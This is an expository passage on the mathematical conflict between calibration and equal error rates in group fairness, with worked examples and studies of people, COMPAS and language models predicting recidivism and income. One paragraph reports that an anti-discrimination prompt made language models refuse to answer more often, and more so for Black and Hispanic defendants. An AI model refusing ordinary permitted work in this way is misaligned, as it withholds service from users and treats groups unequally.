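A fair classifier (a program that makes yes/no predictions) and a fair human expert can produce unfair results when cases are divided between them. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) describes a classifier and an expert who each have equal false negative rates across groups and are each right half the time. They are reliable on different cases, so it makes sense to send each case to the one that handles it well. But any way of dividing the cases that makes the combined decisions right more than half the time also makes the false negative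 rates unequal across groups.

### Learning over time

The table argument also covers people and models that change their approach as results come in, although Kleinberg and colleagues describe a fixed rule. At the end of the year the auditor has one table of all the decisions, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the rows came from one rule. If the office flagged too many correct claims from A in the spring, it can compensate in the autumn. This will change the year's totals, but the resulting table still cannot meet both criteria.

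Learning can also create gaps in error rates. In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) studied a learner that follows several advisers and gradually works out which to trust. Each adviser has equal error rates in both groups. In their first construction, there are two advisers and two groups of equal size. Each group has as many positive as negative outcomes, and the only irregularity is that the pattern of outcomes changes halfway through. A learner that ignores group membership cannot both perform about as well as the best adviser and keep error rates equal. In a second construction, a learner that uses group membership also fails. The first result is separate from the conflict with calibration because it arises even with equal base rates.

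Experience could instead help by changing the claims. If the office found that a confusing question caused many of the errors in A, it could rewrite the form. The base rates might then converge, and if they became equal, calibration and equal error rates would no longer have to conflict.

### Training a model to meet both criteria

Training adjusts a model to reduce a numerical penalty. A developer could combine one penalty for miscalibration with another for unequal error rates. But when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no model can bring both penalties to zero. Training ends at a compromise that depends on how heavily the developer weights each one.

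For example, training might raise every score in B by 18%, from 0.8 to 0.944 and from 0.2 to 0.236, and leave A's scores unchanged. This halves the gaps between the groups' average scores. The average for correct claims in B rises from 0.24 to 0.28, compared with 0.32 in A, and the average for claims with errors rises from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.68 in A. But only 80% of the claims in B with a score of 0.944 contain an error, and the scores imply about 378 errors in B, which has only 320. The heavier the penalty for unequal averages, the further training would push up the scores in B and the less accurate they would be as probabilities.

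Published methods tend to pursue one side of the conflict. Hall and colleagues trained a small model to rate written reasoning for bias, then had a language model reason through each case 32 times and gave the better-rated attempts more weight in a vote. On the COMPAS data, this reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% while maintaining accuracy. They measured the gaps in error rates but not calibration, so it is unclear whether a "high risk" verdict came to mean different things in the two groups. Xian and colleagues use a language model's probabilities to train a second, simpler classifier to meet whichever criterion the user selects. They tested equal flag rates, equal false positive rates, equal true positive rates, and both error rates together.

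*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) examined both error rates and calibration for a retraining method called FairDream. The method brought the error rates of men and women closer together but made calibration less equal, and the retrained model overestimated the chances of both groups. The theorem does not require a model to overestimate both groups, so only part of this result was unavoidable.

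Instructing a model is less reliable than training it. Xian and colleagues observe that prompts asking a model to "assign labels equally across groups" can work inconsistently. Hall and colleagues found that telling a model to avoid biased reasoning made its decisions fairer in some tasks but considerably less accurate. Even a model that followed instructions perfectly could not satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, because no set of answers does.

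### Why greater capability does not change the result

Chouldechova's formula for the false positive rate is an identity, so it holds whoever or whatever raised the flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. The formula reproduced both groups' false positive rates with no numerical error. It would hold just as exactly for a better predictor.

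*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* stresses that the impossibility is mathematical, not computational. A computationally hard problem has an answer that a better method might find sooner, but this problem has no answer outside the theorem's exceptions. A more capable model might predict some outcomes almost perfectly, but that would bring it close to one of those exceptions, not disprove the theorem.

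### What the theorem does not excuse

The theorem applies to every decision-maker, but some can still be more unfair than others. Suppose a prejudiced official flags the same claims as the benefits office, plus another 100 correct claims from A. The false positive rate in A rises from 20% to 40% and the predictive value falls from 80% to 67%, while B's figures stay at 5.9% and 80%. Group A is worse off by the standards of both ProPublica and Northpointe. The original gap in false positive rates was unavoidable, given calibrated scores and the evidence the office had, but the additional 20 points are avoidable bias.

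Miconi warns against using the incompatibility to excuse obvious injustice. Smola and Smola also hold that designers remain responsible, since they still decide which differences between groups to accept and what to get in return. An office that cites the theorem in its defence should therefore be able to state which criterion it meets and show that the gap between groups on the other is no larger than meeting the first requires.

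The table does not always contain enough information to settle whether a procedure is fair. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics even though people might judge their fairness differently. For example, late paperwork might cause errors in one office, while in another it might only be a sign of living in a poor district, where something else causes them. The two offices' tables could have the same groups, flags and outcomes in every row, so to tell the offices apart, an auditor would have to investigate where the errors come from and how each office uses the evidence.

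## What happens when people and language models are measured?

An audit can show how close a particular decision-maker comes to each criterion, and some are far from both. It can't refute the theorem. If a table seemed to satisfy both criteria despite different base rates and imperfect predictions, it would contain a counting error. Broward County is a good place to compare decision-makers, because people recruited online and, later, language models judged some of the same defendants as COMPAS.

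### People and COMPAS on the same defendants

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's data. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had each judge 50 defendants. For each defendant, participants read a short paragraph giving age, sex, charge and criminal record, answered yes or no to whether the person would commit a crime within two years, and then learned whether they were right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's answer counted as the group's decision. Another 400 participants did the same task with the defendant's race added to the paragraph.

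Without knowing race, the participants' majority judgment was right about 67% of the defendants, while COMPAS was right about 65.2%. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the two agreed on only 69.2% of defendants. They disagreed about the other 308, and the accuracy figures imply that the majority was right about 163 of them and COMPAS about 145.

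Although people and COMPAS often disagreed, Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both were more likely to flag Black defendants by mistake, each with a false positive rate close to 40% for those defendants. Dressel and Farid had calculated their rates from majority votes. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues (2020) recalculated them from individual answers and repeated the experiment with new participants. Neither group of participants was shown the defendants' race. They then ran a larger experiment in which the descriptions stated the defendant's race, included a photograph, did both or did neither. The table gives the results, with COMPAS's rates for the whole county in the last row.

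| Who judged | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid's participants, race hidden | 46.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 42.7% |
| Repeat of that experiment | 45.3% | 36.1% | 32.2% | 42.3% |
| Larger experiment, race hidden | 48.6% | 37.8% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| Larger experiment, race as a word | 47.7% | 38.7% | 27.5% | 37.8% |
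| Larger experiment, word and photograph | 44.7% | 38.2% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| COMPAS, whole county | 44.9% | 23.5% | 28.0% | 47.7% |

People who never learned a defendant's race still wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white defendants. Mallari and colleagues suggest that the profiles themselves may explain this, since 57% of the Black defendants in the sample had a new arrest, compared with 37% of the white defendants.

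From these base rates and the error rates, we can estimate that a participant's "yes" was right about two-thirds of the time for Black defendants and about half the time for white defendants in every version of the experiment. The corresponding figures for COMPAS across the county were 63% and 59%. The participants came closer than COMPAS to equal error rates but were further from predictive parity, and they met neither criterion. The comparison is rough because the base rates differ more in the sample than in the county, and because both sets of figures use ProPublica's inflated count of new arrests.

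Telling participants the defendant's race made surprisingly little difference. Dressel and Farid found no significant effect on accuracy or fairness, and in the larger experiment the word alone had none either. The word and a photograph together lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants by about four points and raised their false negative rate by about two, while accuracy barely moved. (The photographs came from a research database and showed other people of the same age, race and sex.)

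Mallari and colleagues also presented the same profile sometimes as a Black defendant and sometimes as a white one. In this process-level test, participants predicted a new crime slightly less often for the "Black" version (54% of the time, compared with 55%), even though similar participants judging real profiles had mistakenly flagged Black defendants more often. The two findings are compatible because both versions of a swapped profile had the same criminal record, while the records of the real Black and white defendants differed.

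### When the task is harder for people

Dressel and Farid's participants had an unusually easy version of the task. They saw only a few facts, most of them highly predictive, and, unlike judges, they learned the answer after every case. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues varied the feedback, the amount of information and the base rate. Their 645 participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

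Under conditions close to the original ones, Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result: participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They also tested predictions of arrest for a violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants in that data set had. COMPAS was then right 89% of the time, but so was a prediction that nobody would be arrested for such a crime. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. They overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the lower base rate.

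For two other data sets, Lin and colleagues added ten facts to some descriptions, on matters such as employment and substance use. The extra facts helped a statistical model rank people better, but hardly helped the participants. In one data set, the half of the cases that participants considered riskiest included 58% of the people who later returned to prison, compared with 50% for picking at random and 74% for the LSI-R, an established risk assessment tool. A claimant's letter may contain useful evidence, but whether it improves an official's or a language model's scores depends on how well they use it.

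Neglecting base rates affects which of the two criteria a reviewer meets. A reviewer at the benefits office who assumes that half of all claims contain errors will take the earlier verdict of "serious concerns" to mean an 80% chance of an error in both groups, although in B it means only 65%. If the evidence on file is equally informative in both groups, the reviewer's error rates will be equal and the scores will be miscalibrated. So a reviewer may come close to error-rate balance by ignoring how rare errors in claims are in B. This might help explain why Dressel and Farid's participants had smaller gaps in error rates than COMPAS and a larger gap in predictive value, although Lin and colleagues varied the base rate between sets of cases rather than between racial groups.

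Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, examined the calibration of the original participants as a crowd. He scored each defendant by the share of 20 people who predicted a new arrest. Probabilities from two statistical models were much closer to the actual rearrest rates than the crowd's scores were. The crowd was overconfident, with many scores near 0 or 1, and its calibration seemed even worse when participants knew the defendant's race. Part of this overconfidence comes from how Bansak built the score. If 20 people all think a defendant has a 60% chance of a new arrest, all 20 will predict one, and the crowd's score will be 1. But Lin and colleagues asked for probabilities directly and still found that people overestimated risk where new arrests were rare.

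### Language models on the same defendants

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's NeMo. They gave the models the same descriptions of 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid (2018) had given their participants, and asked the same question. On average, the models' accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's, although as far as Mallari and colleagues knew, nobody had trained them for the task.

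The models agreed with the human majority in 83% to 87% of cases and with COMPAS in 60% to 67%. This may be weak evidence about how the models reason, because they and the participants worked from one short paragraph, whereas COMPAS drew on 137 variables. Two decision-makers given the same few facts would probably agree often even if they had little else in common, since both could rely on an obvious fact such as the number of prior convictions.

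All three language models flagged more people than went on to have a new arrest, overall and within each racial group, while the participants and COMPAS flagged about the right number overall. Flagging more people than are rearrested must produce more mistaken flags than misses, so the models made more mistaken flags than misses in every group, including white defendants. COMPAS, by contrast, made fewer mistaken flags (349) than misses (461) for white defendants across the county.

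The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, smaller for white defendants and smallest for Black defendants. By Thorndike's measure, the number of flags divided by the number of positives, the models were therefore harsher on white than on Black defendants, the reverse of what Miconi calculated for COMPAS. Yet they still flagged Black defendants almost 50% more often than white or Hispanic defendants, because a larger share of Black defendants had a new arrest. Neither the flag rates nor Thorndike's ratio shows how close the models came to equal error rates, which requires counting mistaken flags and misses separately in each group.

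Mallari and colleagues then added an instruction to ignore protected characteristics such as race and to treat discrimination as illegal. Earlier research had found that this reduced bias in Anthropic's Claude, but here its effects depended on the model. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama 3.2 flagged far fewer people, and its accuracy fell for almost every group and version of the prompt. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black defendants. The instruction also made the models refuse to answer more often. Refusals were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones, so if a refusal counts as a third verdict, the instruction gave the models another way to treat groups differently.

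Other changes to the prompt also affected the models' answers when they should not have. Adding a photograph of a face changed the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, and a blank image had much the same effect. When the prompt included the defendant's COMPAS score, all three models became more accurate and flagged a smaller share of defendants than the base rate. A measured error rate therefore applies only to a model used with a particular prompt, so an office that changed its prompt after an audit would need another audit.

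### Language models' scores

Yes-or-no answers give little information about calibration. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) obtained probabilities from 17 language models by asking whether people in the US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each prompt listed ten facts about a person, such as age and sex. These facts do not determine income, so a well-calibrated model would often have to give a probability well away from 0 and 1.

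Cruz and colleagues first posed the question as multiple choice and read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer. Most models ranked people by income better than a simple statistical model did, but their scores were badly calibrated. Cruz and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bands and averaged the difference between the scores and the actual share of high earners in each band. This calibration error ranged from 0.14 to 0.63 for the language models, compared with 0.03 for the statistical model. Models further trained to follow instructions were overconfident, while those without this training tended to give scores too close to 0.5.

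Asking for a probability in words often improved calibration. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, though ranking became slightly worse. The same model can therefore look poorly or quite well calibrated depending on how the auditor obtains the score.

A model can be well calibrated overall but not within each group, so Cruz and colleagues also compared the three largest racial groups in the data. The instruction-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B did worst, giving Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. For Yi 34B the difference was 0.13. None of the other models had a gap this large, and some of the models without instruction training erred in the opposite direction. If a lender used either of the two worst models and required a score of 0.6, a Black applicant would need a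 considerably better chance of a high income than an Asian applicant to get a loan.

A gap of this kind can move a model away from both calibration and equal average scores. High incomes are less common among Black than among Asian Americans, so these models scored the group with the lower base rate too low relative to the other. Suppose the benefits office did the same and scored every claim in B 0.17 too low, at 0.63 and 0.03 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Its scores would no longer be calibrated in B, and the two groups' average scores would be further apart. For claims with errors, B's average would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.68 in A. For correct claims, it would fall from 0.24 to 0.07, compared with 0.32 in A. To bring the averages closer together, the office would have to raise B's scores.

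### More recent evidence

The language models in these studies came out in 2023 and 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Newer models might have smaller or different gaps. Some evidence also suggests that training can change these gaps. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe an audit by Lee and colleagues of language models that predicted housing placements. Lee and colleagues found that further training on summaries of caseworkers' notes could improve both accuracy and measures of fairness between groups.

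Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, on a different task, writing code for predictive tools in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each setting, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. For example, a child may have been safe because the family received help after an investigation. A tool trained on all the records might then rate similar children as low risk, although they would be in danger if nobody investigated. One remedy is to train the tool only on children whose cases the agency did not investigate, provided the records contain the facts that influenced the decision whether to investigate.

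Without guidance, the first six models that Zhang and Coston tested never addressed this problem in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models addressed it in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. When the prompt specified what to estimate, the required assumption and the procedure, the models wrote suitable code 99% to 100% of the time.

Audits measure both calibration and error rates against the recorded outcome. If staff at the benefits office phoned suspicious claimants and corrected their forms before anyone recorded an error, the auditor's table would list those claims as correct. Scores could be perfectly calibrated to that table and still be wrong about claims that nobody checked. If staff phoned claimants in A more often, the recorded base rates would be misleading too. Zhang and Coston cite a related fault in a healthcare algorithm that predicted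 spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its scores seemed well calibrated by race for spending, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

Recent audits show that statistical tools, like language models, can be calibrated unequally across groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) notes that scores that ignore race and gender can easily be miscalibrated by group, because groups may differ in risk even after a model accounts for all its inputs. It cites findings that credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers and that criminal risk assessments tend to overestimate it for women.

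Developers who aim for equal error rates can get fairly close. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a search among simple models for predicting reoffending, all within 1% of the best one on the measure used in training. The search reduced the largest difference in error rates between any two subgroups to 5%. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on people who reoffended and people who didn't, was only about 70%. When two subgroups have very different base rates, such a model's flags must be right noticeably more often in one subgroup than in the other.

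## How large is the conflict, and does better prediction shrink it?

The theorem rules out a gap of exactly zero between the groups, but few people would mind a gap of half a point. The averages used in the proof also give the size of the gap.

### The size of the forced gap

With p, x and y as in the proof (a group's base rate and the average scores of its negative and positive people), calibrated scores satisfy

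pA = pA × yA + (1 − pA) × xA

pB = pB × yB + (1 − pB) × xB

Now write A's averages as B's averages plus the gaps between them, so that yA becomes yB + (yA − yB) and xA becomes xB + (xA − xB). Putting these into the first equation and subtracting the second gives

(pA − pB) × (1 − (yB − xB)) = pA × (yA − yB) + (1 − pA) × (xA − xB)

The right side is an average of the two gaps in scores, weighted by the shares of positive and negative people in A. The left side is the difference in base rates multiplied by the distance of B's scores from perfect prediction. That distance is 0 when prediction is perfect and 1 when everyone in B has the same score.

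In the benefits office, the left side is 0.18 × (1 − (0.5 − 0.235)) = 0.132. On the right, the gap is 0.18 for claims with errors and 0.085 for correct claims, which also averages to 0.132. This value is the *forced gap*, the part of the difference between groups that is unavoidable once the scores are calibrated. It grows as the difference in base rates grows and as predictions get less accurate. It cannot exceed the difference in base rates, and it equals that difference when the office knows so little about B that it scores every claim there 0.32.

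Only the weighted average is fixed, so the office can move the gap from one kind of claimant to the other. Suppose it improved A's scores until A's correct claims averaged 0.235, the same as B's. Under calibration, A's claims with errors would then average 0.765, and the gap for those claims would grow from 0.18 to 0.265.

### Sharper predictions

The table shows what happens as the office's two scores move towards 0 and 1 while remaining calibrated.

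| Scores | Mistakes per 1,000 claims in each group | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | Forced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 200 | 20% and 5.9% | 20% and 50% | 0.132 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 | 10% and 4.0% | 10% and 22.7% | 0.074 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 50 | 5% and 2.2% | 5% and 10.9% | 0.039 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 10 | 1% and 0.5% | 1% and 2.1% | 0.008 |

Better prediction shrinks the conflict when the gap is measured in points. Between the first row and the last, the number of correct claims flagged in A falls from 100 to 5, and the forced gap falls by 94%.

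The ratio between the groups' false positive rates changes much less. A correct claim in A is 3.4 times as likely to be flagged as one in B in the first row, and still more than twice as likely in the last. Under Chouldechova's formula, when predictive values are equal, this ratio equals the ratio of the groups' base-rate odds, 2.125, multiplied by the ratio of the shares of errors caught. Better prediction brings the second ratio close to 1 but does not change the odds. Someone who looks only at the ratio of false positive rates will therefore see little progress, even though far fewer people are wrongly flagged.

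Prediction also has to improve in both groups. Suppose the office gained access to payroll records that settled every claim in A but covered nobody in B. The average score would then be 1 in A and 0.5 in B for claims with errors, and 0 in A and 0.235 in B for correct claims. Both gaps would be wider than they are now, but their weighted average would still be 0.132, because A would score higher on claims with errors and B on correct claims, so the gaps would partly cancel.

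### Outcomes that are hard to predict

A more capable model can narrow the conflict only as far as the evidence allows. Errors on a benefits form already exist when the office reviews the claim, so a model that checks the form against letters, wages and earlier claims might find nearly all of them. But whether a defendant will commit a violent offence in the next two years depends partly on events that have not happened yet. If some defendants with identical files will offend and others will not, no model can use the files to tell them apart.

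In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how strong evidence must be when the outcome is rare. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is the share of people with the outcome who are flagged, divided by the share of people without it who are flagged. If 3% of defendants will be arrested for a violent felony, the odds before any flag are 3 to 97, so a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to bring them to even odds and be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6.

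In Broward County, COMPAS gave a high score for violence to 39.6% of the people later arrested for a violent offence and to 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. High scores were correct 47% of the time because a broad definition of violence made the base rate 17.3%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 3%, they would be correct about 12% of the time. Recalibrating would not help, because it changes people's scores without changing their order.

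Evidence this weak leaves the forced gap close to its maximum. At a 3% base rate, the calibrated scores for that COMPAS flag would be about 0.12 for flagged defendants and 0.02 for everyone else, and their distance from perfect prediction would be 0.97. Almost all of the difference in base rates would therefore appear as a gap in average scores. That gap might be only two or three percentage points, but it could still matter to a judge. If the base rates were 5% and 2% and the flag had the same error rates in both groups, a flag would be correct 18% of the time in the first group and 8% in the second, by Pollanen's projections.

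These estimates come mainly from tools that use criminal history and administrative records, and the worked figures come from a single county, so better evidence might exist. But to reach a likelihood ratio of 32, a model that read each defendant's whole file would have to achieve more than five times the ratio of the best current tools. Pollanen opposes gathering more intrusive data to attempt this.

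### When the criteria hold approximately

In the approximate version of their theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues allow a proportional error ε, so that a tolerance of 1% lets the average score of positive people in one group be 1% higher or lower than in the other. The same tolerance applies to negative people and to calibration at each score. They prove that one of two things must then be true. Either the base rates differ by at most f, or positive people in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f, where

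f = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105. The office's base rates differ by 0.18, so to meet all the criteria within 1% it would have to give claims with errors an average score of at least 0.895. Its present averages are 0.68 and 0.50. But f rises quickly with the tolerance and reaches 0.18 at 2.25%, where the theorem no longer requires a minimum average score. The office might still be unable to meet these looser criteria, but this theorem does not rule it out.

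The accounting identity is more useful for calibrated scores. If the office wants to keep both gaps in average scores to five points or less, the distance of B's scores from perfect prediction must fall from 0.74 to at most 0.05/0.18, or 0.28. If the office accepts gaps of 18 points, it needs no predictive ability, because giving everyone their group's base rate as a score produces gaps of that size.

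Smola and Smola approach the question by counting criteria. They consider a calibrated score that satisfies the best m criteria among positive people and the best m among negative people, where the best criteria are those along which the scores vary most. The average distance between score and outcome is then at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × |pA − pB|)

where a claim with an error and a score of 0.8, for example, is 0.2 away from its outcome. The more criteria the score satisfies, the closer to perfect it has to be, but the bound tightens slowly. Calibration by itself keeps the average distance in B at or below 0.435, so the bound adds nothing there until m passes 160. To guarantee an average distance of 0.1, m would have to be about 3,100. Smola and Smola present the bound as a result about rates and warn against using it to certify a particular score.

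### Is the conflict small in practice?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility matters less than is often assumed, because practitioners rarely need exact equality. Depending on the setting, they think a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable. From the base rates and the tolerances, they work out which combinations of error rates and accuracy remain possible, and call this set the *fairness region*. An office can calculate this region before it builds a model. When they replace accuracy with predictive value, the analysis is harder, so they use numerical approximation.

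Bell and colleagues conclude that small tolerances leave many models possible even when base rates differ moderately. They report finding such models in experiments on five real data sets. Suitable models could be more common when only a few people can be selected, for example for loans or interviews.

The benefits office's present scores illustrate both findings. Suppose the office flags a random selection of the claims that score 0.8, chosen to catch the same share of errors in each group. Predictive values are then 80% in both groups and false negative rates are equal, so only the false positive rates differ. If the office tolerates a 10-point difference in those rates, it can catch half the errors in each group, with false positive rates of 12.5% and 5.9%. If it tolerates only 5 points, it can catch about 38% of the errors, and at 2 points about 15%.

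So the office can meet even a strict tolerance, but it does so by flagging fewer people. When it flags hardly anyone, both false positive rates are near zero and cannot differ by much. This probably helps explain why near-equality is easier when places are scarce. In all three versions, a correct claim in A is still 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as one in B. Whether the conflict counts as small depends on whether the office sets its tolerance as a difference or a ratio.

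Bell and colleagues make a good case that near-equality is often achievable for yes/no decisions, but their argument does not cover calibrated scores. A point in the fairness region is also only a combination of rates that the arithmetic allows. A model can achieve those rates only if its evidence is good enough, and they could test that only on their five data sets.

Adjusting an existing model can also increase disparity when its gaps are small. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a standard method that sets a separate cut-off for each group, using eight evaluations that ranged from lending to healthcare. The method reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where flag rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5. The five failures among the large gaps may be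 measurement artefacts, because each reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the cut-offs on fresh data.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that closing the gap has smaller drawbacks than it seems to. They trained models on the COMPAS data and looked for one that flagged Black and non-Black people at nearly equal rates. That model was 30.93% less accurate for Black people and 4.51% less accurate for non-Black people than the most accurate model. These losses seem to be measured against COMPAS's own ratings, since they used a separate data set to find out who was arrested again.

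Measured against those arrest records, mistaken flags fell from 63 to 2 for Black people and from 27 to 1 for non-Black people. But the model failed to flag more people who had a new arrest, up from 107 to 250 Black people and from 124 to 171 non-Black people. (The article reverses the usual labels for the two kinds of error here.) Total mistakes rose from 321 to 424. The article reports equivalent results for a model constrained to have equal error rates.

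Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these are mistakes in predicting rearrest, a biased stand-in for reoffending. They cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests less accurately might predict offences more accurately. This argument is plausible, but without data on actual offending nobody can tell whether the constraint corrects the bias by the right amount. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that it could correct too much or too little.

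Their argument does matter for the size of the forced gap, which depends on the base rates. If the real difference in reoffending were half the recorded difference in rearrests, scores calibrated to reoffending would have half the forced gap, provided they were equally far from perfect prediction.

### Separating the forced gap from avoidable bias

An auditor can extend the identity to scores that are not calibrated. Call a group's average score minus its base rate its *overscoring*. Rearranging an equation that Smola and Smola prove gives

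weighted average of the two gaps = (pA − pB) × (1 − (yB − xB)) + A's overscoring − B's overscoring

The prejudiced official described earlier in effect raises the scores of 100 correct claims in A from 0.2 to 0.8. This raises the average score of correct claims in A from 0.32 to 0.44 and the weighted average of the gaps from 0.132 to 0.192. The average score for all of A is now 0.56, against a base rate of 0.50. This overscoring is avoidable, and it accounts for the 0.06 increase in the weighted average of the gaps.

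Scores with no overscoring can still be unfair. If the office threw away B's files and gave every claim there a score of 0.32, its scores would remain calibrated and the forced gap would be 0.18 by the identity. But 0.048 of that gap would come only from discarding evidence. An auditor should therefore build the best calibrated score possible from the same files and calculate the forced gap for that score too. The auditor should also check calibration at each score, because overscoring some people and underscoring others can cancel out in the average.

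For flags, the auditor can divide Chouldechova's formula for one group by the same formula for the other. The Broward County counts give these figures for COMPAS:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| Mistaken flags per correct flag | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Share of people with a new arrest who had a flag | 72% | 52% | 1.38 |
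| False positive rate (the product of the three rows above) | 44.9% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

Recorded base rates account for most of the ratio that ProPublica reported. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, which raised the ratio, while its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants lowered it. The rest isn't necessarily bias, because a single cut-off on calibrated scores can produce the same pattern, as it does in the benefits office. To learn how much of it was avoidable, an auditor would have to test other cut-offs and better evidence, and check whether the arrest records reflect what people did.

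Pollanen gives an invented example in which the evidence produces a large gap between two groups although their base rates are equal. In each group, 3% of people will be arrested for violence. A tool counts ten risk markers, such as earlier arrests. Police watch one group more closely, so each marker appears on the records of 35% of the people in that group who won't be arrested for violence, compared with 15% in the other group. The tool flags 62.4% of the people in each group who will be arrested for violence. Among those who won't be, it flags 14.8% in the heavily policed group and 1.1% in the other. Its flags are right 11% of the time in the heavily policed group and 64% of the time in the other. Recalibrating the scores would make them reflect this difference but wouldn't reduce the number of mistaken flags. To reduce that number, the tool would need evidence that distinguishes people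 who will be violent from people whom the police stop more often.

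## When does the theorem have nothing to say?

Every result so far starts from a complete table, with one row per person and a correct outcome in each row. Many tasks do not produce such a table. The outcome may not exist, or staff may record it for only some people or record it wrongly. A decision based on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome, and some fairness tests do not use outcomes.

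### Tasks without an outcome

The theorem doesn't apply when a language model drafts reference letters, because a letter contains no prediction that later events could prove right or wrong. Nobody can sort the people described into positives and negatives, so there are no error rates to equalize and no scores to calibrate. The same is true when a model explains a tax rule or rewrites an email. An auditor could still compare how often letters for men and for women mention leadership, because that comparison, like comparing flag rates, requires no outcome. The theorem becomes relevant once somebody uses the letters to predict something. An employer who interviews only candidates with glowing letters is predicting who will do the job well, and later performance can show whether the employer was right.

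Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that group fairness criteria do not carry over to general-purpose language models. Calibration and equal error rates require a population, a use, and a recorded fact to check predictions against. A court can test a risk tool on local defendants, but a general-purpose model has no comparable population, because its training text is not a database of people and its users give it many different tasks. The information a model should disregard also depends on the task. A lender may want it to ignore gender, but someone writing an email about a situation with important gender dynamics needs it to take them into account.

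Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot satisfy even one fairness criterion across all its uses. They call this claim stronger than the conflict between criteria, but the two claims differ in kind and neither implies the other. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that two criteria conflict within a single well-defined task, where an office could meet either one alone. Anthis and colleagues argue from the variety of tasks and populations, and they acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically. If the benefits office uses a general-purpose model only to flag claims, the theorem applies in full, because the task has a population, a use and an outcome, which removes most of the obstacles Anthis and colleagues describe. Those obstacles are present again when claimants ask the same model to draft their letters, so the theorem no longer applies.

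For open-ended answers, researchers can compare quality instead. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a good answer. A patient's sex, for instance, can matter to medical advice. When the difference should not matter, they trained a language model to answer both prompts equally well, as judged by a reward model, a program that rates answers. Because the reward model might rate the same answer differently depending on the group named in the prompt, in one version of the method they swapped the group words in one answer and rated both answers under the same prompt. Ordinary training against a reward model had raised the overall quality of answers but widened the differences between groups. The new methods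 narrowed those differences without lowering overall quality. The theorem sets no lower limit on the difference in quality between groups, because this comparison does not use outcomes.

### Outcomes recorded for only some people

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are designed to predict. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most methods for fair prediction do not account for this.

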